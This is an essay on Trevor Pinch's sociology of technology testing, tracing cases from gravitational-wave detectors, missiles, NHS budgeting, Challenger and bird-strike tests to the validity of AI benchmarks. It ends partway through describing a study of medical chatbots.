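# Trevor Pinch's sociology of testing and the validity of AI evaluations

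## How sociologists came to study technology tests, 1981 to 1992

Trevor Pinch (1952–2021) was a British sociologist who took his first degree in physics and later taught at Cornell University. He worked in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make, accept and use scientific knowledge and technologies. In 1993 he published an article arguing that anyone who reasons from a test of a technology to its real use makes a projection, which other people can dispute. The article was not about artificial intelligence, but AI developers, regulators and customers face the same problem when a system passes a test and they want to know what the result implies about its use.

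An evaluation is any organised test of an AI system's abilities, behaviour or risks. A benchmark is an evaluation that compares systems using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Deployment is the use of an AI system by real users or on real systems. A hospital manager who buys a model because of its benchmark score is using an evaluation to predict how the model will perform in deployment, and that prediction is only as good as the similarity between the test and the hospital's use of the model.

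Pinch came to this problem through a decade of earlier studies, most of them by sociologists in Britain. The first studies were of physics experiments.

### The experimenters' regress

In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins began fieldwork among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint radiation that moving masses should give off according to Einstein's general theory of relativity. One of them, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, had hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, shielded it from vibration and fitted it with crystals that turned any ringing into an electrical signal. In 1969 he claimed to have detected gravitational waves, with about seven peaks in the signal a day. Other physicists doubted this because a universe that produced so much radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other detectors then failed to find the waves, according to *Detecting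 Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's teaching notes on Collins's work.

Weber found fault with all six experiments that seemed to refute him, and his critics found fault with five of them. Collins saw a circle in this dispute. A null result counts against Weber only if the detector that produced it was good. Building a good detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so inspecting the apparatus cannot settle whether it is good. The only reliable check is whether it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, which is what the physicists had built the detectors to find out. Collins set out the argument in 1975 and ten years later named it the experimenters' regress, as he recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018).

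Some of Weber's critics thought calibration offered a way out of the circle. They fed electrostatic pulses of known strength into their bars, persuaded Weber to do the same, and found their detectors at least as sensitive as his. This method works only if an electrostatic pulse affects a bar in nearly the way a gravitational wave would. One researcher objected that it does not, because the pulse acts on one end of the bar while a wave acts on the whole bar. He tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar instead. Weber accepted the pulses, though Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that Weber could have held out longer by refusing them. The check meant to settle the dispute therefore rested on a judgement that the artificial signal was enough like a real one, and someone who knew the apparatus well could reject that judgement.

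The dispute ended around 1975 for nearly everyone except Weber and his supporters. Most physicists with null results had hedged, since a null result might mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, traces the change to the physicist Richard Garwin, the first to state in print without hedging that Weber was wrong. Others then did the same. A member of the group behind the decisive publication told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a null result "would have just sunk without trace".

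The physicists Collins interviewed judged one another's work partly by reputation, the size of a physicist's university, and even nationality. Collins concluded that they could not have judged it by any set of scientific criteria. Feiten points out that this does not follow, because people may use poor criteria when better ones exist. The objection seems fair, but it does not undermine the calibration episode, because the disagreement there was about physics. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, also attacked Collins's account. Collins replied that Franklin had misread him, and that he had not argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

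By 1981, Collins had narrowed his claim. He had given up trying to show that the physical world is a social construct and held only that data do not settle a question in the short term, as long as some scientists are willing to argue. The regress also ends once scientists agree on the right answer. Physicists detected a gravitational wave in September 2015, and once the field accepted the detection, they had an agreed result against which to judge later experiments.

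### From scientific facts to working machines

Pinch had studied a controversy in solar physics much as Collins had studied Weber. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), he and the Dutch scholar Wiebe Bijker proposed to treat machines as sociologists were by then treating scientific facts. They complained that researchers who studied science and researchers who studied technological innovation had hardly tried to bring their work together. From the sociology of science they took David Bloor's rule that a sociologist should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, so that the acceptance of X-rays, which exist, needs the same kind of explanation as the acceptance of N-rays, which do not. They also took two concepts. Interpretative flexibility means that people can reasonably understand the same finding, or the same artefact, in different ways. Closure is the process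 by which they stop disagreeing. Weber's critics reached closure once Garwin had published, and Pinch and Bijker looked for the same process in the history of the bicycle.

Pinch came to think that sociologists following this programme had to show that whether a machine works also depends on assumptions somebody could challenge. Otherwise, a critic could accept that a television set means different things to different people and still hold that whether it works is a plain physical fact. Engineers establish that a machine works by testing it, so sociologists needed to study tests. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, describe how, in the late 1980s, sociologists of technology gave tests the importance that laboratory experiments already had in the study of science.

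Pinch and Bijker wrote more boldly than Collins. They said that the explanation for why people accept or reject a claim to knowledge lies in the social world rather than the natural one. The studies of testing that followed need only a weaker claim, that informed people can disagree about what a machine will do elsewhere when all they have is a test result.

### Missile accuracy

The case Pinch would later rely on came from the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie. His chapter "From Kwajalein to Armageddon?", about the accuracy of American intercontinental missiles, appeared in 1989 in *The Uses of Experiment*, which Gooding, Pinch and Schaffer edited.

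The United States test-fired these missiles from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to Kwajalein lagoon in the Marshall Islands. Officials used the results to derive the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. The official figure for the Minuteman III was 200 yards. Strategists then applied such figures to a different route, from silos in the United States over the North Pole to silos in the Soviet Union, some 6,000 miles along which no one had ever flown a missile.

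According to MacKenzie, supporters of manned bombers argued for a while that successful shots at Pacific islands did not show that the missiles would work in a real nuclear war. They had an interest in saying so, since bombers and missiles competed for the same role. But there were also physical reasons for doubt, which The New York Review of Books explained in November 1980. Once the missile's rockets burn out, the warhead flies free like an artillery shell, so its accuracy depends on the data that engineers loaded into the guidance computer beforehand. The guidance instruments cannot distinguish a tug of gravity from a movement of the missile. If gravity along the route varies in a way the engineers did not allow for, the missile makes a false correction and goes off course. Winds and changes in the density of the upper atmosphere add more error on the way down.

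Garwin, the physicist who had helped discredit Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, was among the doubters. He was concerned with bias, the distance between the centre of a cluster of shots and the target. Engineers removed it by firing, measuring the miss, adjusting the instruments and firing again until the shots centred on the target. Each new model of missile, and each slightly different range, brought a new bias, and nobody had ever calculated one in advance. In a war both sides would be firing north for the first time, with no test shots to correct by. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, had made a similar point in 1974, when he told a Senate subcommittee that nobody could ever know "what degrees of accuracy would be achieved in the real world".

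Colonel Alan MacLaren replied for the air force that it understood gravity and the atmosphere well enough, and that these factors were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". This is a reasonable kind of answer, because a good enough model of gravity over the pole would make up for the lack of polar test flights. But the reply that the magazine printed contains no figures, and the test data were secret, so an outsider could not check the air force's work, and actual use could not settle the question short of a nuclear war.

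Drawing on the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, MacKenzie held that any test can be challenged. He wanted to explain why people mostly accept test results as fact anyway, not to find out who was right. In Marres and Stark's summary, his answer was that accredited practitioners share a convention about what counts as adequate testing, and a result that meets it is usually accepted. The bomber lobby's challenge made the convention visible because people with standing and a motive refused, unusually, to go along with it. MacKenzie developed this work in a book, *Inventing Accuracy*. 4S, the learned society of the STS field, has since suggested in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* that the book's treatment of weapons testing may apply to AI.

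### Clinical budgeting in the National Health Service

Pinch's own study of a test, written with Malcolm Ashmore and Michael Mulkay, was about clinical budgeting. This system gives hospital doctors a budget and some freedom in how they spend it, in the hope that they will weigh the cost of treatments. In their 1992 chapter, "Technology, Testing, Text", the three call it a social technology because its purpose is to change how people behave, even though it may come with software.

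Iden Wickings, a former health service administrator who ran a research unit called CASPE, started a trial in 1979 with government money. In three districts of the National Health Service, managers and clinicians were to draw up agreements that set spending in advance for different parts of clinical care. In 1983 a government inquiry led by Roy Griffiths, a former supermarket executive, recommended this sort of budgeting across the service. The inquiry seems to have relied largely on Wickings's research.

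The results were poor. In East Birmingham the managers did not cooperate and Wickings abandoned the trial early. Oldham and Southend made much less progress than he had expected. His team looked for changes in spending on drugs, X-rays and consumables, compared overall use of resources with control districts, and examined how doctors managed patients and which cases they took. None of these measures gave firm evidence that clinicians had changed what they did. The team's report of 1985 admitted that it might sound perverse to call the trial encouraging, and then offered seven points of encouragement:

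1. Management teams in Oldham and Southend were still paying for staff to support the system.
2. The project had produced technical developments which other districts, chosen to demonstrate management budgeting, had adopted.
3. A minority of consultants liked the system and used it, and some useful changes followed, chiefly that clinicians and managers talked to each other in a more cooperative spirit.
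4. The ward sisters in Southend enjoyed holding budgets.
5. A member of the Griffiths team had visited Southend and come away impressed enough to advocate something similar.
6. The National Evaluation Group, which the health department had set up to monitor the trial, had supported it in an interim report.
7. Signs of success were limited, but even fewer people had suggested that the overall approach was wrong.

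Conference audiences laughed when the sociologists read the list out. The sociologists remarked that five of the seven points (all but the third and the seventh) showed only that the experiment had convinced important people of its success.

Wickings's team explained the disappointing results by pointing to the conditions of the trial. The health service had gone through a reorganisation, staff changes and some industrial action during those five years, and the team asked readers to judge the results against that background. The Evaluation Group argued similarly and declared the system sound "in principle". Pinch and colleagues saw this as a reversal of MacKenzie's missile dispute, because Wickings's team cited a difference between test and use to soften a failure, whereas the bomber lobby had cited one to discredit a success. The argument can serve both purposes because anyone can cite the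 circumstances of a test to explain its result. Pinch and colleagues cautioned in a note that its use against a successful test may be peculiar to missiles, which are among the few technologies that people test exhaustively and have never used.

The reorganisation did happen, but the excuse is weaker than it looks. In 1985 the health economist Tony Culyer, introducing an article by Wickings and a co-author, mentioned in passing three recent major reorganisations of the health service. If upheaval was that common, there would seldom have been the calm that the budgeting system needed, and the trial conditions may have been typical of ordinary use.

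The Evaluation Group's support does not add much either. The group published its favourable interim report in April 1985, eight months before Wickings's team had written up the research. One member later told the sociologists that the government had wanted to move ahead and had hurried the group into reporting. He also felt the group had been pushed into helping the experiments work when it should have evaluated them as they stood.

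The analysis so far treats the trial as a test, as the three sociologists did without much hesitation in a 1987 draft. A referee, Gerard de Vries, prompted them to reconsider. Wickings had told them in an interview that he disliked the words "experimenting", "success" and "failure". He saw his projects as a way of gradually learning the conditions under which such budgets might work. In the published chapter, Pinch and colleagues concede that their argument is much weaker on this view. The ward sisters' enjoyment then counts as a real achievement, because a system that nurses will not use is bound to fail. The reorganisation becomes part of what the researchers were there to learn about, rather than an excuse for a failed test, and the conditions of testing become hard to distinguish from the conditions of use.

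They did not excuse Wickings entirely. His report used the language of experiments throughout, he had never publicly disowned it, and he agreed in the interview, laughing, that this had something to do with how one obtains government money. Near the end of the chapter, they also raised a question about the talk of learning: if nobody has tested the system rigorously, how can anyone be certain that any learning took place?

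## Pinch's 1993 article: testing as projection

In his 1993 article "Testing—One, Two, Three ... Testing!", Pinch turned from particular tests to testing in general. Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville write in *Testing in the Wild* that its central claim is that testing in any situation involves a projection of performance.

### From a test result to a claim about use

A projection from test to use has two premises and a conclusion:

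1. **Test result:** the machine did a certain thing under the conditions of the test.
2. **Similarity judgement:** those conditions are like the conditions of use in every respect that affects whether the machine does it.
3. **Claim about use:** the machine will do the same thing in use.

Rooksby and colleagues watched a small software company test a "push server", a program that sends one message to many mobile devices at once. The programmers guessed that their customer had about 1,000 users. Five people were available, so each set a computer to simulate 1,000 connections, and the server sent its message to all 5,000. To conclude that the server could handle the customer's 1,000 devices, the programmers also had to assume that simulated connections from five office computers load a server much as real devices do. Real devices lose their signal and reconnect at awkward moments, which a simulation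 may leave out.

The programmers could have repeated the test a hundred times without finding out whether this matters, since every run would have used only simulated connections. A trial with fifty real phones would have helped, but somebody would still have had to judge whether fifty phones in an office are enough like a thousand phones around the country. Each further test can narrow the gap. People still have to use what they know about phones and servers to judge whether the remaining differences are harmless, because the test result does not show this.

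Testers also cannot list all the differences and check them off. The sociologist John Downer, who cites Pinch's article, calls this the problem of relevance. A test must resemble the world in all the ways that matter, but Downer points out in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that there are potentially infinitely many to consider, and that testers have no rigorous method of showing they have considered enough of them.

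Pinch had made the point more strongly in a 1992 chapter with Ashmore and Mulkay, in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society*. The chapter treats similarity and difference as interpretations that people place on objects rather than as properties of the objects. The argument about projection does not need this stronger claim. Whether a dropped connection crashes the server depends on the server, not on what anyone thinks, but the programmers have to decide before they know whether it will.

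People make similarity judgements about failures too. When the programmers doubled the load to 10,000, one of them warned that his own computer might not manage its share. If the test had failed, they could have blamed that computer and continued to trust the server. A test can pass or fail, and people can judge it similar to actual use or not, so there are four possible arguments. The disputes over missile accuracy and clinical budgeting include examples of three.

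| | Test and use said to be alike | Test and use said to be different |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | It worked in the test, so it will work in use. (The air force on its missiles) | It worked in the test, but that does not show that it will work in use. (The bomber lobby on the same missiles) |
| **Fail** | It failed in the test, so it will fail in use. (A regulator who rejects an engine) | It failed in the test, but it may still work in use. (Wickings's team on clinical budgeting) |

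People who use the arguments in the right-hand column often want them to prove more than they do. If test and use differ, a pass is weak evidence that the technology will succeed, but it is not evidence that it will fail. Likewise, an excuse for a failed trial leaves the technology untested and gives nobody a reason to adopt it. *The User Paradox in Technology Testing* (Hetland, 2011), which draws on nearly thirty years of following trials of communication technology, describes experimenters who look for external causes when a technology disappoints them and seldom question their own picture of how it should work.

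### Prospective, current and retrospective testing

Pinch distinguished three kinds of test by whether they assess how a technology will perform, is performing, or has performed.

Prospective testing happens before a technology is used, and the tester projects forward from a trial to later use, as the programmers did. Current testing checks a technology already in service. Someone who presses the test button on a smoke alarm learns that the battery and horn work, and projects from this that the alarm will respond to smoke, which the button may not test. Retrospective testing usually follows a failure. Investigators reproduce part of what happened and project backwards from the reconstruction to the event.

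Even real use may not give retrospective testers a plain answer, as the American Patriot missile suggests. The Patriot was supposed to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991. According to Collins and Pinch in *The Golem at Large*, American and Israeli forces fired 159 Patriots at 47 Scuds. Officials first reported complete success. As government agencies looked more carefully, the estimate fell to 60 per cent, then to 25 per cent "with confidence", and finally to one Scud destroyed in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. Collins and Pinch warn that the low figures count only the kills investigators could be sure of, so the true number may be higher. Even after the war, people had to infer what had happened in the air from debris and craters.

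### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right solid rocket motor. The joint's seals, which included rubber O-rings, failed to stop hot gas from leaking out while the propellant burned. All three kinds of test appear in the history of these seals.

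Prospective tests early in the programme had indicated a serious flaw in the joint. The Rogers Commission records that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not accept this implication, and that NASA did not accept its own engineers' view that the design was unacceptable. Both organisations declined to project from the bad test results.

Once the shuttle was flying, engineers could examine the seals from each flight. They used these inspections retrospectively, to learn how the seals had performed, and prospectively, to argue about how the seals would perform next time. They found heat damage after some flights, but those shuttles had come back safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

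The air on the launch pad was 36°F on the morning of the accident, according to Teitel, a writer on the history of spaceflight. The night before, Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53°F. This was the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight, rather than a measured point at which they stop working. The engineers refused to project beyond the temperatures at which a shuttle had already flown.

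NASA found the temperature data inconclusive, according to Rogers Commission testimony by Thiokol's Allan McDonald. Thiokol's managers then withdrew their advice, although their engineers still opposed the launch. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, company executives and Marshall project managers rejected the calls for a delay. The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Rogers Commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

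Two graphs in the report show how the flight record could look inconclusive or alarming, depending on which flights were plotted. The first plots only the flights with damaged seals and shows no obvious pattern, because damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The second adds the flights without damage, which let the Rogers Commission compare damage rates. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

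Both sides in the dispute were projecting, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. If the data really were inconclusive, they were no better support for a confident prediction of safety than for a prediction of disaster. By launching anyway, the managers in effect required the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous, when they could have required proof that it was safe.

The Rogers Commission called the decision flawed. Collins and Pinch argue that blame is much harder to assign than people usually suppose. They have a point, because the commission drew its second graph after the accident, when everyone knew which flights and which variable to look at. But the undamaged flights were already on record the night before the launch, so somebody could have made the better comparison then. This counts against treating the two projections as equally reasonable.

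### Testing the user

An O-ring works if it seals, but many other technologies work only if people use them as expected, and manufacturers cannot be sure that they will. In a usability trial, a manufacturer invites people to try a product and watches how they use it. Pinch argued (1993, p. 36, quoted in Hetland) that such a trial is less about projecting how the machine will perform than about "the projection from test to actual use of the user!"

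The similarity judgement then concerns people. The manufacturer has to assume that volunteers who have instructions and nearby staff will behave like customers who have neither. This is risky partly because people, unlike rubber, react to being in a trial. Hetland reports that participants in trials of communication systems tended to prefer whichever medium the experimenters had suggested would work best. A manufacturer who projected that preference on to the public would be treating the effect of its own suggestion as evidence of what customers prefer.

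A trial can also limit what its users are able to show. When the Norwegian telephone company tried out distance education in rural Norway, it presented the system as a "virtual classroom", and the comparison guided what it tested and what it ignored. The company chose this comparison because it thought people would not buy a product they did not recognise. But the trial could then reveal little about uses that did not resemble a classroom.

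### Is every test equally doubtful?

If a critic can always find some difference between test and use, a regulator needs a reason to trust some test results more than others. Pinch and colleagues gave a partial answer in 1992 when they wrote that people can challenge any of the assumptions behind a working machine in principle, but that some remain "more closed than others in practice". This describes which assumptions people dispute, but not whether they are right to leave the rest alone. NASA's managers, for example, left a bad assumption unchallenged for years.

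Collins and Pinch go further and deny that one person's view of a technical matter is as good as another's. They also admit that the disputed cases they chose are not typical, since nobody argues about whether voltmeters work, for example. Their answer still needs an account of why one similarity judgement deserves more trust than another, and Downer's work on aircraft engines provides much of that account.

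Before the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new aircraft engine, the manufacturer has to show that the engine can survive a collision with birds. Downer studied these tests in a 2007 article and described them again in 2009. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it up to its maximum climbing speed and fire an unplucked four-pound bird into it from a cannon, or an eight-pound bird if the engine is very large. The engine fails if it disintegrates, catches fire, will not shut down afterwards or throws fragments of blade through its casing. It must also take in eight birds of one and a half pounds in quick succession, and then sixteen of three ounces, without losing more than a quarter of its power.

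A bird-strike test differs from a real collision in many ways, as Downer (2009) explains in *Epistemological Chicken*. For example, the engine sits on a frame instead of a wing, and it may be a different colour from the engines in service. A critic would have no grounds for objecting to the colour, but could object to the choice of bird. Testers often use chickens because they are cheap, but aircraft seldom hit chickens, and engineers have found that a small change in a bird's volume or density can greatly alter the damage it does. When a cormorant wrecked an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson called the species "chunkier, meatier" than a "looser, watery bird".

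The doubt about flocks is more serious still. The tests include no volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks, and in January 2009 Canada geese forced US Airways Flight 1549 down into the Hudson River. Some of these objections therefore have more evidence behind them than others. The regulator also has reasons for its choices. For instance, it prefers freshly killed birds because a frozen bird may contain ice if thawed too little and may dry out if thawed too much. Downer thinks the regulator has good arguments in most cases, though he insists that no bird-strike test is beyond challenge.

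The best support for a projection is a record of earlier projections that came true. Aviation has one, and Downer argues that its safety depends on this record far more than on tests. Regulators commonly require that a critical part of an aircraft should run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. A single part would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers therefore install duplicates and multiply the probabilities. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that two such parts both fail is

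0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. But the sum is valid only if the two failures are independent, and tests of one part at a time cannot establish that. A flock of geese can hit both engines at once.

Predictions of a new airliner's reliability turn out to be about right, although this reasoning implies that nobody should be able to make them. Downer's explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly, build many nearly identical aircraft and learn from what goes wrong in service, so a new model closely resembles older ones with long histories. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up such a record, so their regulators really do have to rely on tests and models, and Downer trusts the resulting figures much less. Downer's later book *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to deep-sea drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence systems.

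How accurate a similarity judgement must be also depends on the claim it supports. The historian Edward Constant, whom Downer quotes, objected to sceptics about testing that "most of our stuff works most of the time". That is a fair reply for a push server, which its owners can restart, but a weaker one for a reactor, where the claim is that a meltdown will practically never happen and a small mistake about similarity could make that claim false.

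### Missile defence and the public test

Testers sometimes know how to make a test more realistic but have reasons not to. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes how this happened with the American system for destroying nuclear warheads in space. Spinardi takes the idea of a similarity judgement from MacKenzie's work on missile accuracy and does not cite Pinch's article.

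The system's interceptors carry no explosive, so they have to collide with the warhead. Only the last of four flights fully succeeded in the first series of trials, in 1983 and 1984, and one of two succeeded in the second, in 1991 and 1992. Two hits in six would be a poor record for a working defence, but Spinardi regards the test conditions as the more fundamental problem. The defenders typically knew in advance what the target was, when it would come and from which direction. In later trials the target even carried a satellite-navigation transmitter or a radar beacon, because no suitable radar could track the early part of its flight. Most tests had no decoys, or decoys that were easy to tell from the warhead.

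General Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, sensibly defended simple tests. He told Congress in 2001 that if engineers add complications too early, they will find it hard to work out why a test failed. A test meant for learning does not have to resemble war closely. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's director of testing, had said in 2000 that the programme was never designed to give realistic results so soon, and that its results could not support a full decision to deploy.

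The next four interception attempts, in 2001 and 2002, all hit. The one after that failed on 11 December 2002, and six days later President George W. Bush ordered deployment to begin. His administration argued that a limited defence was better than none and that the military would learn by operating it. From then on, each flight also had to persuade Congress and the public that a system costing around $10 billion a year worked, which made it what Spinardi, borrowing a term from Collins, calls a public experiment. After two more failures, a review team stressed in 2005 that successful tests would send a strong message to America's adversaries.

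The tests became easier in the respect that critics cared about most. None of the interception tests between 2002 and 2008 included a decoy, although earlier ones had. None took place at night, when a warhead is not warmed by sunlight and is harder for the heat-seeking interceptor to find. In September 2006 the interceptor hit its target for the first time in almost four years, on a flight that the agency had advertised as a test of sensors. Successes of this kind add to the list of test results but weaken the case that the tests resemble actual use.

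The tests of 2006 and 2007 also improved on earlier ones by using a new flight path, and the 2006 test was the first interception to rely on an operational radar. Spinardi writes only that deployment "may" have made the agency afraid of failure. Each flight cost about $100 million, which was reason enough to hold few, and officials said that computer simulation had reduced the need for more. But engineers can trust a simulation only where they have checked it against real flights, and most flights had covered a narrow range of distances and closing speeds.

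## Do AI benchmark results carry over to real use?

Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024) applies the sociology of testing to generative AI. One of its examples is Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Google reported a score of 90% for a capability it labelled "general", against 86.4% for ChatGPT. The score came from MMLU, a benchmark that consists entirely of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

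Grill calls capabilities contested constructions, meaning that a statement such as "this model can reason" depends on someone's choice of tasks, prompts and scoring rule, which others can dispute. He also thinks a capability belongs to a situation more than to a model. One ChatGPT user got a correct diagnosis that doctors had missed, but someone with different symptoms and a different prompt may get worthless advice.

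The companies that choose and publish these tests also profit from good results, which Grill regards as a conflict of interest. Outsiders often cannot check the companies' claims. When Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was an early form of artificial general intelligence, critics complained that they lacked the data to verify it, much as nobody outside the US Air Force could check its work on gravity. A conflict of interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that a score is wrong. Grill's facial recognition example is stronger because it identifies a specific difference between test and use. Developers claimed high accuracy until critics pointed out that the test images included too few dark-skinned people, which anyone with the images could confirm.

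Grill cites Pinch's 1993 article once, alongside the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, to support the point that a test always reflects a partial perspective and cannot cover every possible situation. He does not discuss Pinch's account of projection. Most work on that problem in AI comes from educational and psychological measurement.

### Validity belongs to a claim

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a test result. On the view associated with the psychologist Samuel Messick, nobody can judge a test's validity without knowing what someone wants to conclude from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*, using the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person might conclude from its score that it can also answer linear algebra questions from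 a textbook, while another might conclude from the same score that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first conclusion is fairly safe because the two kinds of problem call for similar techniques, but the second needs far more evidence.

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence under five headings:

- **Content validity:** whether the problems cover everything the claim is about.
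- **Criterion validity:** whether the scores agree with, or predict, some other result that people already trust.
- **Construct validity:** whether the problems measure the ability in question and nothing else.
- **External validity:** whether performance holds up in other settings, such as problems in a different format.
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people use the scores in this way, for instance if researchers neglect other kinds of reasoning.

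Pinch's similarity judgement comes closest to external validity. Construct validity matters more for AI than it did for missiles. A missile test directly supports a claim about where the next missile will land, whereas AI developers often infer an ability, such as reasoning, from a score, and then infer from that ability how the system will perform in many different uses. No one can observe the ability directly, so both inferences need support.

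Salaudeen and colleagues warn against discarding a benchmark that fails to support a broad claim, because it may still support a narrow one. The distinction matters in practice, they explain, because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and therefore which developers have extra obligations. If those benchmarks do not track risk, the classification is a poor guide to which models are risky.

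### Joining one projection to the next

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats the argument from a score to its use as a series of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks whether these inferences connect. The question is pressing for AI because a developer may study the model, a software company may study the product, and a customer may study the finished work, and then someone else combines the results.

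Reynolds takes the idea of projection from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman and does not cite Pinch. Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a point about induction. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the first emerald examined afterwards. Examining more emeralds before the date cannot show which prediction is right. Similarly, a model's correct answers to a legal benchmark fit both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions about a text supplied with the question". These descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law for itself, and more benchmark questions of the same kind would not help to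 choose between them.

Reynolds's main principle concerns two such steps in a row. If C₁ and C₂ are inferences and Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its purpose, then

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ after C₁).

This can happen in two ways. The first is that the steps leave a gap between them. Suppose that a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when given the legal texts, and that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research product's drafts. A law firm might conclude that its reviewed memos will be reliable. But suppose the product also overlooks a controlling case, one that a court would have to follow, in a fifth of its searches. The benchmark involves no searching, and the lawyers check only the citations they can see, so a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both percentages are correct.

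Sellers advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. But Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose results Reynolds reports, found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries to tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

To catch such gaps, Reynolds has evaluators describe the start and end of each step under five headings: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A model on its own and a model connected to a database are different objects, even if they share a brand name. If the end of one step differs from the start of the next, the argument needs evidence that the difference is harmless.

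The second kind of failure can occur even when all five headings match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The probability of a given final result is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. A study of lawyers' reviews usually supplies only P(Z | D), an average over all the systems. To see the danger, suppose a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one produces 40. The low scorer's defects are invented citations, and reviewers catch all 40. The high scorer's are missing cases, and reviewers catch five of the ten. Overall they have caught 45 out of 50, or 90%. Anyone who applies that average to both systems will expect one defective memo from the high scorer and four from the low scorer. The true figures are five and none, so the prediction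 gets even the order wrong.

Reynolds gives a longer example with invented results. A firm of employment lawyers in Ontario wants to use an AI product for two types of question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The firm tests the product on 200 past requests of each type, then tests it again with irrelevant cases added to the search results. Lawyers review every draft. The firm decides beforehand to accept the product for a type of question only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos are defective, and if no untraceable citation remains.

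| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

The second row is unresolved because two defects in 200 are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.11%, just over the limit. The study neither supports nor undermines the developer's benchmark, because a trial of only one system cannot show whether higher scores go with fewer defects. Instead of projecting from the benchmark, the firm now projects from its own past requests to its next ones, which is a much smaller step.

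Reynolds and Pinch agree that a test result does not include a rule for applying it to new cases. Reynolds also rejects a bare assertion that test and use are alike, but he is more hopeful than Pinch that evaluators can find better grounds for the comparison. They can sample the real cases, vary a condition they suspect affects the result, draw on what they know about which differences matter, or repeat the study at a new site. A projection from test to use may then be judged "supported" for a stated purpose, whereas Pinch would stress that somebody could still challenge it. Reynolds concedes that Downer's problem of relevance remains, since observation never gives evaluators a complete list of differences to check. Evaluators must still judge whether test and use are similar, though the audit makes that judgement easier to inspect.

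### Checking benchmarks against use

Benchmark designers seldom supply evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

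Reusing an existing test can introduce an unintended difference between the test and real use. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is poor evidence of how well the model solves problems with large numbers. Still, the review mostly documents missing evidence. A benchmark that nobody has compared with real use may predict it well, but finding out requires measuring performance in both.

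Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots as a source of medical advice. They gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten scenarios in which somebody has symptoms at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

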